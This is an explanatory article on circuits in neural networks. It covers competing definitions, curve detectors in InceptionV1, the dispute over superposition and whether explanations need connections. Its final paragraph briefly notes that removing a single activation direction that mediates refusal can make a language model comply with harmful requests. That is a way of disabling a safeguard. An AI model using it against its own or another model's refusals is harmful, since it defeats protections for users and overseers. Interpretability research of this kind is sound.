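# Circuits in Neural Networks: What Counts as One, and Whether Explanations Need Connections

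## What is a circuit in a neural network?

A circuit is a part of an artificial neural network that researchers propose as the mechanism for one particular behaviour, such as recognising a zebra in a photograph. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers from its internal parts. An image classifier learns millions of numbers during training. Nobody chooses them by hand, so the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Circuit researchers try to explain one behaviour at a time by finding a small portion of the network that produces it and working out what each piece contributes.

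The word "circuit" took on its present sense in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about an image classifier. Researchers have since applied it to language models and newer kinds of vision model, and its meaning has shifted. Some now use it for a list of units, some for a list of connections, and some for both. The difference is easy to miss because the published diagrams all look much the same, with arrows joining dots.

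### Neurons, channels and features

A neuron in such a network takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on pixels, each later layer works on the output of the one before, and the last gives a score for each possible class.

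A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so a curve detector works in the top left corner as well as in the middle. The copies of one detector form a channel, and the channel's output is a map of where the pattern appears. The connection between two channels in neighbouring layers is therefore also a small grid of weights, which can be five by five in InceptionV1, the classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. Activity at a given spot in the earlier channel excites the later one if the weight for that spot is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

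A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one feature, and many neurons in InceptionV1 seem to do so. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them represents 25 possible relations at once. Olah and colleagues therefore treat a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.

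The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If two features rarely occur together, the network can let their directions overlap with little effect on its performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every feature, so finding such neurons doesn't by itself establish superposition.

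### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches; an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the version called ViT-Base, and adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also includes a vector called the class token, which corresponds to no patch. All these vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-Base), each with an attention part followed by an MLP block, and the class token's final state determines the classification.

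Patches exchange information through attention. Each ViT-Base layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every position in the image, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is closer to the older kind of network. It has a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons and performs the same calculation on each position separately.

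Each head and MLP block adds its output to the vectors it works on, and the running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel. At any depth it contains the original input vectors plus the output of every earlier component, so a head in layer 9 can pick up what a head in layer 2 contributed without any layer in between passing it on. They show that multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one gives "virtual weights" that link the two directly, however far apart they are. They also show that the heads within a layer act independently and add their results together, so researchers can treat each head as a separate unit.

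### From network to graph

To look for a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a directed graph, called the computational graph. A node is any part they treat as one unit, and an edge is a connection from one node's output to another node's input. In a convolutional network like InceptionV1, the edges run between neighbouring layers. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component an edge to every later one.

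Much of how a circuit is drawn is up to the researcher. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists choosing the level of detail as a step before the search for a circuit. For example, ViT-Base has 156 nodes, not counting the input and output, if each attention head and MLP block is a node. If each hidden neuron in the MLP blocks is a node instead, those blocks alone have 36,864. The nodes can also be learned features, which usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The number of nodes then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

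The choice of edges is just as flexible. An attention head uses its input as query and key, which together determine where it attends, and as value, which determines what it copies. Conmy and colleagues treat these as three separate inputs to each head and count 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which studies vision transformers, gives all the heads in a layer one shared receiving node, while each head still sends its output separately. This produces about 2,000 edges in ViT-Base, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from how the edges are defined, so a claim that a circuit uses "five per cent of the edges" means little unless one knows which graph it refers to.

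The choice of nodes can also change what a study finds. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studies the same model and task with learned features as nodes instead. The new circuit agrees closely with the old one, but it also shows that the model handles sentences beginning "Mary and John" slightly differently from those beginning "John and Mary", a distinction earlier studies had not made.

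### Four definitions

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. They include the weights because they hoped to read an algorithm directly from them. In their glossary, edges connect only features in adjacent layers.

Work on language models loosened the 2020 definition. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour, without mentioning weights. A node can be a neuron, a head or any other term in the computation, and they point out that this is coarser than the earlier definition. Although their definition includes edges, in practice they selected heads and tested the circuit by switching off the heads outside it. The result is a node-level circuit, a list of nodes with all the connections among them still in place. They kept all the MLP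 blocks, whereas later studies select among those too. Conmy and colleagues adopt the same definition but search by removing one edge at a time, which produces an edge-level circuit, a list of edges that the researcher can keep or remove separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that some authors have extended the word further, to cover information flow in general.

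Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of the network's edges, with nodes included only as the ends of those edges. They define it this way because a list of nodes shows which information the network encodes but not how that information travels, and because one polysemantic neuron may take part in several circuits through different connections.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lets the circuit-finding method determine whether components are nodes or edges. It defines such a method as anything that takes a set of example inputs and returns a yes or a no for each component. A further rule turns the chosen components into a subgraph. Chosen nodes keep every edge among them, and chosen edges include the nodes at their ends. Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer co-wrote both 2026 papers, so even close collaborators don't always make the same choice.

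A made-up network shows how far apart the four definitions are. Each of its inner nodes is a single neuron, and it has ten edges:

```
input → A (stripes)          A → C     A → scores
input → B (horse outline)    B → C     B → scores
input → G (grass)            G → C     G → scores
                             C (striped horse) → scores
```

Suppose the network recognises a zebra by combining stripes and a horse outline at C, which then raises the zebra score. The direct edges from A and B to the scores help with other classes, perhaps tabby cats and plain horses, and the network doesn't use grass to recognise zebras.

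| Definition | The zebra circuit |
|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | The features stripes, horse outline, striped horse and zebra score, with their weights, for instance A → C +0.9, B → C +0.8, C → zebra score +1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | The nodes A, B and C. Seven edges stay in place, including A → scores and B → scores |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Five edges: input → A, input → B, A → C, B → C, C → scores |
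| Anani and colleagues, with a method that selects nodes | A yes, B yes, C yes, G no; drawn out, the same seven edges as for Wang and colleagues |
| Anani and colleagues, with a method that selects edges | Yes for five edges and no for the other five; drawn out, the same subgraph as for Żukowska and colleagues |

Everyone agrees that A, B and C matter, but they disagree about whether to include the edges A → scores and B → scores. A list of edges can leave these two out, but a list of nodes can't, because dropping A would also cut A → C. The 2020 glossary's definition doesn't cover them, since they skip a layer. But the weights in the first row show that stripes excite C, which the other rows don't show. A list of edges without weights would be the same even if stripes counted against a zebra.

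### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a node matters by ablating it, which means replacing its value with an uninformative one and seeing how the output changes. If the zebra score collapses without C, then C was contributing to it. Replacing the value with zero can do damage unrelated to the information the node carried, because later nodes may rely on its usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and instead used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a head is passing on a name but removes which name it is. Researchers also ablate many nodes at once. They ablate everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit can do the task alone, or the circuit itself to see whether the rest of the network can do the task without it.

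Activation patching takes the replacement value from a real input. It uses a clean input, which contains the information the task requires, and a corrupted input, which lacks it. For a zebra, the corrupted input might be the same photograph with the animal cut out and plausible background painted into the gap. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted photograph and stores its internal values, then runs it on the clean photograph with one stored value substituted. If the zebra score falls, the part that was replaced was carrying information about the zebra. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method to using zeros or averages because they argue that those push a network too far from any state it could reach. However, a mixture of two runs is also a state that no single photograph produces. Researchers can also patch a single edge. In the drawn network, they can give the scores the corrupted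 value of A while C still receives the clean one. If the zebra score stays high, the edge A → scores can be removed.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree first about what the nodes should be. Heads, channels and neurons are parts of the network, but any of them may do several unrelated jobs. Learned features are often easier to name, but they come from a second network, and an explanation built on them depends on how well that second network reproduces the first. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of research that have developed around this choice. In one, researchers look for the components behind a capability across a set of examples, and in the other they trace features through the network on a single input.

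Researchers also disagree about whether a circuit has to specify its edges. Most circuit work on vision models has selected neurons, channels or features, which can seem sufficient because the trained weights already fix how the selected units connect. Żukowska and colleagues object that some of those connections may have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained.

Definitions also differ in which tests a circuit must pass. Wang and colleagues proposed three requirements: faithfulness (the circuit alone performs the task as well as the full model), completeness (it contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). Their own circuit failed the hardest versions of these tests. Żukowska and colleagues require only faithfulness in their definition of a good circuit, and they allow some loss of performance. Whether a circuit counts as faithful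 also depends on which inputs are checked. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits for which a verifier proves that the output stays close to the full model's throughout a continuous region around the input. The proofs took longer and gave circuits of similar size. All of the proven circuits stayed faithful across the whole region, but a substantial share of those checked by sampling did not.

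## What did the first circuits in an image classifier show?

Researchers at OpenAI found the first circuits while trying to understand InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Chris Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018, and in 2020 he and his colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in networks trained for different tasks.

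The group had the least evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Curve detectors appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but the group hadn't shown that the same pattern of weights produced them each time. They thought circuit research could continue if universality was false, but not if either of the other claims was.

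The claim about circuits rests on the idea that researchers who know what two neurons respond to should be able to make sense of the weight between them. The group expected the weights to be a mess, but many had an obvious meaning. Their most detailed example is a family of neurons that detect curves.

### What the curve neurons respond to

Ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them, much of that time on neuron 379.

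Neuron 379 fires in about 11 per cent of cases. To find out what activates it, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve facing the wrong way. The labels matched the activations well. Images that strongly activated the neuron contained curves in its preferred orientation, and those that pushed its summed input furthest below zero contained curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

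Weak activations were harder to interpret and far more common than strong ones. When images are weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of its output. The group attributed part of the remainder to labelling mistakes, because many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

They found those faint curves by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which shows how much it raised or lowered the neuron's activation on a given image. This also helps prevent misreading what a neuron detects. Many of the images that activate neuron 379 most strongly are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could mistake it for a clock detector. The weighted inputs show that it responds to the curve of the clock's rim.

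The group also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. Some drawings raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles excited the neurons less than smooth arcs did. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile. When the group rotated a curve, one neuron's response weakened as the next one's grew. Some orientations had no neuron of their own. The group thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

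### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. The curve detectors in the third, mixed3b, get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. The sketch below shows the five-by-five grids of weights for a detector that responds most strongly to an arch, with signs in place of numbers and dots for weights near zero.

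```
From an early curve detector      From an early curve detector
with the same orientation         with the opposite orientation

    .  +  +  +  .                     .  -  -  -  .
    +  .  .  .  +                     -  .  .  .  -
    +  .  .  .  +                     -  .  .  .  -
    .  .  .  .  .                     .  .  .  .  .
    .  .  .  .  .                     .  .  .  .  .
```

The positive weights in the left-hand grid lie along the arch, so the later neuron fires when the early detector finds a small piece of similar curve at each point along it. In the right-hand grid, a piece of curve facing the opposite way inhibits the later neuron at each of those points. If the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arch that lines up better with the early detector. Curve detectors that prefer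 other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. This regularity across neurons would be hard to explain if the weights were a by-product with no function.

The negative weights seem to keep the later curve neurons from responding to curves that face the opposite way. *Curve Detectors* reports that the early curve neurons in mixed3a also respond weakly to these reversed curves, while those in mixed3b don't. Judging from the grids, an upside-down arch weakly excites the early detector on the left but strongly excites the one on the right, and the inhibition from the second seems to outweigh the excitation from the first.

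Line detectors contribute in a similar way. A line along the curve is evidence for it, but many parallel lines suggest a repeating texture such as fabric, and the curve neurons seem to respond less when parallel lines run beside the curve. The curve neurons also respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. These lines may suppress earlier edge detectors that would otherwise inhibit the curve neurons, but the group had several explanations and did not favour any of them.

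Inhibition also shapes a larger circuit for dog heads, which Olah and colleagues traced across four layers. One set of neurons detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A list of these features wouldn't show that evidence for one direction counts against the other.

### A curve detector written by hand

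In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the group's account of the curve circuit by building a curve detector without any training. They set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1, and showed drawn curves to both networks. The handmade neurons responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

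Setting the weights by hand is a harder test than describing a circuit in words, because a vague description isn't enough to choose the numbers. The result shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Those neurons also have many small weights whose role the group didn't understand, and a close match on drawn curves doesn't show what those weights do on photographs.

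### Windows above wheels

Curves are simple enough to draw, but features in later layers are not, so researchers need another way to see what the weights connect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program in which every instruction is visible but the variables have lost their names. To label a neuron, they use feature visualisation, in which a computer starts from noise and adjusts an image until it excites that neuron as much as possible. The resulting image serves as the label.

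The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel gives a small grid of weights like those in the sketch. Choosing an output channel and a position gives a list of weights, one for each input channel. Researchers can then make an image of that weighted combination of input channels at that position.

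For a car neuron in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, this second method gives pictures of windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The neuron detects a car when windows appear above wheels. Someone who knew only that the network has detectors for windows, wheels and cars could guess that the first two feed the third, but wouldn't know that position matters. The method works less well if the weights at one position respond to several very different things, because a single picture can't show them separately.

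*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, an abstract from vision science, criticizes explanations of this kind for leaving out inhibition. It points out that half the learned weights in a typical network are negative and calls "composition-by-parts" accounts fundamentally incomplete. The criticism fits the usual description of the car detector, which includes windows and wheels but no features that count against a car. It applies less to the curve and dog-head circuits, where the 2020 group described inhibition in some detail.

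### Weights between layers that are not adjacent

Many neurons affect each other through a layer in between. InceptionV1 often squeezes a layer into a small number of channels before a large convolution, which saves computation but leaves those channels polysemantic. Voss and colleagues skip them by multiplying the weights on either side. If the first set of weights is *W*₁ and the second is *W*₂, the network computes

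*y* = *W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*x*)

and the "expanded weights" from *x* to *y* are the product *W*₂*W*₁, as if the ReLU weren't there. The five-by-five grids for the curve detectors are products of this kind.

Expanded weights can reveal a pattern that isn't obvious from individual connections. For example, one neuron in mixed3b receives input from many detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights between this neuron and the layer before those detectors show that the detectors together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

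Ignoring the ReLU can also make a strong connection disappear. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect an object's boundary by a change between fine and smooth texture, in either direction. In a simplified version, let *a* be the amount of fine texture on the left and *b* the amount on the right. One earlier neuron computes ReLU(*a* − *b*) and another computes ReLU(*b* − *a*). The boundary neuron adds them, which gives the size of the difference between *a* and *b*. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *a*) = 0, so the expanded weights are zero even though the boundary neuron depends entirely on texture.

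Voss and colleagues usually looked at the largest weights, since each neuron has too many connections to study them all. They didn't know how much the many small weights contribute, and suspected that these might matter most where neurons are polysemantic.

### The car feature and the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that the neuron devoted to cars in InceptionV1 connected most strongly to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. They took this as evidence of superposition. Since dogs and cars rarely appear in the same photograph, the network could store both features in the same neurons and separate them later. They thought the mixing was in some sense deliberate, because the network already had a clean car feature before mixing it with others.

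In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Olah in 2019, withdrew that reading. For the network to store a car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to take input from those neurons together and recover the car from them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that no neuron does this ("nothing reads that combination") and that the spread is ordinary generalisation. The circuit was also the only one of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

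A made-up case shows why this objection is about connections. Suppose neuron P responds to terriers and cars, Q to poodles and cars, and R to hounds and cars. In one network, a later neuron receives input from all three and fires only when all three are active, which happens when the image contains a car. In another network, P feeds only the terrier score, Q only the poodle score and R only the hound score, while other neurons feed the car score.

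Suppose neurons P, Q and R respond identically to every photograph in two networks, but only the first network uses them to store a car feature. Researchers couldn't tell the networks apart by studying what these neurons respond to, and a sparse autoencoder trained on their activations would give the same result for both. Finding a car neuron further on wouldn't be enough either, because its input might come from other neurons. Researchers would have to follow the connections out of P, Q and R. The 2020 essay showed the car feature entering the dog neurons, but superposition also requires something to recover the feature afterwards.

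If the dog neurons do respond to cars, they are polysemantic, but that alone doesn't show superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a short research note, lists ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and two features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. One feature raises the activation of both neurons, and the other raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has no more features than neurons and the two feature directions are at right angles.

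Cammarata's claim that nothing reads the combination is hard to prove, because a later neuron could recover the car through many small weights, which researchers tend to leave out. As a partial test, researchers could cut the connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons and measure the effect on the scores for cars. If those scores fell, at least some information about cars would have to travel through those connections.

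Cammarata has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but this disagreement is about what the neuron detects. In 2020 he and his co-authors ruled out a shared visual feature because feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could settle this without examining later connections, by testing the neuron on drawn V shapes as the group did with curves.

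### Retrained networks

Cammarata bases his broader case on new versions of InceptionV1. He and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. He then trained the network again, keeping the model size and training data the same but adding later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable.

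He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mixed unrelated features because they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most mixing. Cammarata found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has a separate neuron for each kind. He concludes that faults in the original architecture overloaded its later layers, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

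The size comparison is the stronger part of this evidence because it tests a prediction of the superposition account. The 99 to 100 per cent figure depends on what Cammarata counts as easily interpretable, and he warns against treating any single score for a network as precise. The figure also comes from networks with different weights from the one in which the puzzling neurons first appeared. Cammarata partly addresses this by retraining the original architecture and watching its least interpretable neurons develop. He says they grew to cover related features. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

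Other researchers disagreed sharply about its importance. According to *Media Monitor*, one called it a major moment in scientific history, but Chris Potts of Stanford University saw little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. These objections are mostly about how far the claim extends beyond InceptionV1. Later work, including *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), has begun to test the claim on neurons in language models.

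### Curve detectors missing from the neurons

Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. An earlier study of the original InceptionV1 suggests that they matter even for curves. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, including mixed3b. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations *x* as

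*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a direction across the neurons, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present. Training includes a penalty on active features. For mixed3b the dictionary had eight times as many features as there were neurons in the part of the layer under study.

Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves in orientations for which no neuron existed, filling several gaps the 2020 group had noticed. Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve neurons, mainly into one feature for each of its two curves and a third that responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew. Gorton took this as a sign that the third feature might be a failure of the method, but a stronger penalty favours simpler descriptions whatever the network is doing.

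This is a problem for the view that neurons are the right units, because mixed3b is an early layer and the curve family is probably the best understood in the network. Overloading in the last layers can't explain why some curve orientations appear only in combinations of neurons. However, a neuron that responds to two curves is a much milder mixture than one that responds to dogs and cars. Gorton also describes the study as a very early report based on examples.

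Gorton identified the new features by the photographs, synthetic images and drawn curves that activate them, which is evidence of what the features respond to. If no neuron in the next layer uses the extra curve directions, they are open to the same objection as the car feature. The known curve neurons help detect circles and spirals in the next layer, and tracing the weights from the extra directions into that layer would show whether the network uses those directions too.

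## Does an explanation need connections, or only what each unit encodes?

Similarly, researchers know what activates the car feature and the extra curve directions, but not what later layers do with them. How much that matters depends on whether someone wants to explain a behaviour, predict how the network will respond to an intervention, or only detect or change the behaviour. The argument for tracing connections is strong for explanation, weaker for prediction, and weakest for detecting or changing behaviours, because researchers have done both without tracing any connections.

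### Wheels and windows

Imagine two tiny networks. Each has a unit *h*₁ that detects wheels and a unit *h*₂ that detects windows. A unit's value is 1 if its object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The networks differ only in how they combine the two values:

```
car network:      output = ReLU(h1 + h2 - 1)
bicycle network:  output = ReLU(h1 - h2)
```

| Wheel (*h*₁) | Window (*h*₂) | Car network | Bicycle network |
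|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The car network fires for a wheel together with a window, and the bicycle network fires for a wheel without a window. A researcher would correctly label the units "wheel" and "window" in both networks. But these labels can't explain why either network behaves as it does, since they fit the other equally well.

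A list of connections without weights also fails to distinguish the two networks, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ feed the output in both. The networks differ in the weight on the window unit, which is +1 in the car network and −1 in the bicycle network, and in the constant of −1 that keeps the car network from activating when only one object is present. The example therefore favours the 2020 definition of a circuit, which includes the weights, over later ones that leave them out.

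However, a researcher can tell these networks apart without looking at any weights. If a picture has both a wheel and a window, ablating *h*₂ by setting it to zero lowers the car network's output from 1 to 0 and raises the bicycle network's from 0 to 1. Causal tests on nodes can therefore distinguish the two networks, even though a list of labels can't.

The researcher has to choose the picture and the measure carefully. If the picture has no wheel, ablating *h*₂ changes nothing in either network. If the researcher records only the size of the change, both networks score 1. Replacing *h*₂ with its average makes the networks look even more alike. Suppose half of all pictures contain a window, so the average is 0.5. Both networks then compute ReLU(*h*₁ − 0.5) and give the same outputs. Only the direction of the change still distinguishes them, since the car network's output falls to 0.5 and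 the bicycle network's rises to 0.5.

Ablating a node works here because each unit has a single outgoing connection, so removing the unit and cutting the connection come to the same thing. Most units in a real network feed many others. Suppose the window unit also feeds a third unit *m*, which copies its value and inhibits the output:

```
m = h2
output = ReLU(h1 + h2 - m)
```

When the picture contains a wheel and a window, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the researcher ablates *h*₂, *m* also drops to zero and the output is still 1, so the window unit seems to do nothing. But if the researcher sets *h*₂ to zero and holds *m* at 1, the output falls to 0. The direct connection from *h*₂ does carry a signal, but the route through *m* cancels it.

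Holding *m* fixed is an intervention on a node, so researchers can find connections by combining node tests in the right way. However, they are then effectively measuring connections.

### What a mechanism includes

The philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver proposed in 2000 that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that produce it and how these are organised. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this account to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They say a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they can do, how they causally interact, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon.

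By this standard the labels "wheel" and "window" are only part of an explanation. They identify the entities and what switches each one on, but not how each unit then affects the output, and the window unit has opposite effects in the two networks.

The same standard counts against an explanation made only of weights. Millière and Buckner point out that someone could in principle write a whole language model as one mathematical function, and that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The function would include every connection in the model without showing what the parts represent or which of them matter for the behaviour.

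*Implementational Mode*, a web page that sets out what evidence different claims about circuits require, describes a wiring diagram as "more than a list of important heads, and less than an algorithm". Its example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice and send information to other heads that help suppress the repeated name. A researcher could show that information flows this way without knowing what operation either group performs. To claim an algorithm, the researcher would also have to specify those operations and show that the whole procedure is enough to produce the behaviour.

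Claims about connections also take more evidence than claims about nodes. Any head in a transformer can read from heads in earlier layers, so the order of two heads doesn't show that the later one uses the earlier one's output. Being active on the same inputs doesn't show this either, since the two heads may be responding separately to the same thing. *Implementational Mode* asks researchers to patch the edge between the two heads and show that this has a larger effect than patching other routes. If patching each route out of a head has about the same effect, the experiment supports only the claim that the head matters.

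This demand is based on an idea about causation called interventionism. As Millière and Buckner put it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. This is close to a definition of an edge. In the network with the copying unit *m*, the window unit is a direct cause of the output even though ablating it makes no difference.

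Interventionism also explains why reading information out of a network isn't enough. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is probably there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Cammarata withdrew the car circuit for a similar reason.

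In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that much of the wider field of explainable AI has the wrong aim, because its divide-and-conquer strategy doesn't reveal how a trained system works as a whole. Society needs that understanding, they say, for purposes such as safety. They want AI researchers to work out a system's functional organisation using the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences. Their argument supports the view that organisation belongs in an explanation. But it doesn't favour any particular kind of circuit, and the same criticism could apply to a study that explains only zebra recognition.

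How much an explanation must include may also depend on who it is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and cites Kästner and Crook for the view that theorists need something like the scientific method, combining several kinds of experiment and revising their theories. A driver who asks why a camera mistook a shed for a car might be satisfied to hear that it detected windows and something round, but a theorist would want to know why those two detections led it to classify the shed as a car.

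### Wiring and populations in the brain

Someone who prefers to study representations can accept all this and still deny that the organisation must consist of connections between individual units. Millière and Buckner note that neuroscientists describe mechanisms at several levels, from protein synthesis and synaptic signalling to learning and memory. An account of memory can describe organised parts without listing every synapse.

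Neuroscientists have had a version of this argument about the brain. Barack and Krakauer, in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), distinguish a Sherringtonian view from a Hopfieldian one, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from specific neurons that perform operations on signals and pass them along specific connections. On the Hopfieldian view, whole populations of neurons produce cognition by implementing movement within a space of representations or transformations between such spaces. On this view, which neurons are involved and how they connect is secondary.

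Barack and Krakauer side with the population view, arguing that the wiring view is limited in how well it can explain the representation and computation involved in cognition. The debate continued at a 2023 neuroscience conference, where both took part in a session called *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The session's abstract attributes the rise of the population view to recordings from large numbers of neurons and to the many cognitive phenomena that studies of single cells had failed to explain.

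Research on artificial networks uses both views. A circuit of 26 named attention heads fits the wiring view, and a feature defined as a direction across a whole layer fits the population view. But the population view gives little support to explanations that use only labels, because it includes transformations as well as representations. In the wheel and window example, the two units' values together give a point at one of the four corners of a square, and both networks have the same four points. Above the ReLU's threshold, the car network's output grows as the point moves in the direction (1, 1), while the bicycle network's grows in the direction (1, −1). Each direction is also the pair of weights on that network's two connections. Describing only the points would miss this difference between the networks, as would describing only the labels.

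The dispute in neuroscience is mostly about the scale at which to describe the relations between parts, and it only partly applies to artificial networks. Neuroscientists have a practical reason to study populations of neurons, because recording many neurons at once is far easier than mapping the connections among them. In an artificial network, every weight is available from the start, but there are too many to interpret one by one.

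### Predicting what an intervention will do

Some predictions require no knowledge of connections. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models that refuse harmful requests. If a single direction in the model's activations mediates refusal, then removing that direction should make the model comply. This prediction is specific and could turn out false, and a researcher can test it without knowing how the model computes the direction or which later components use it.

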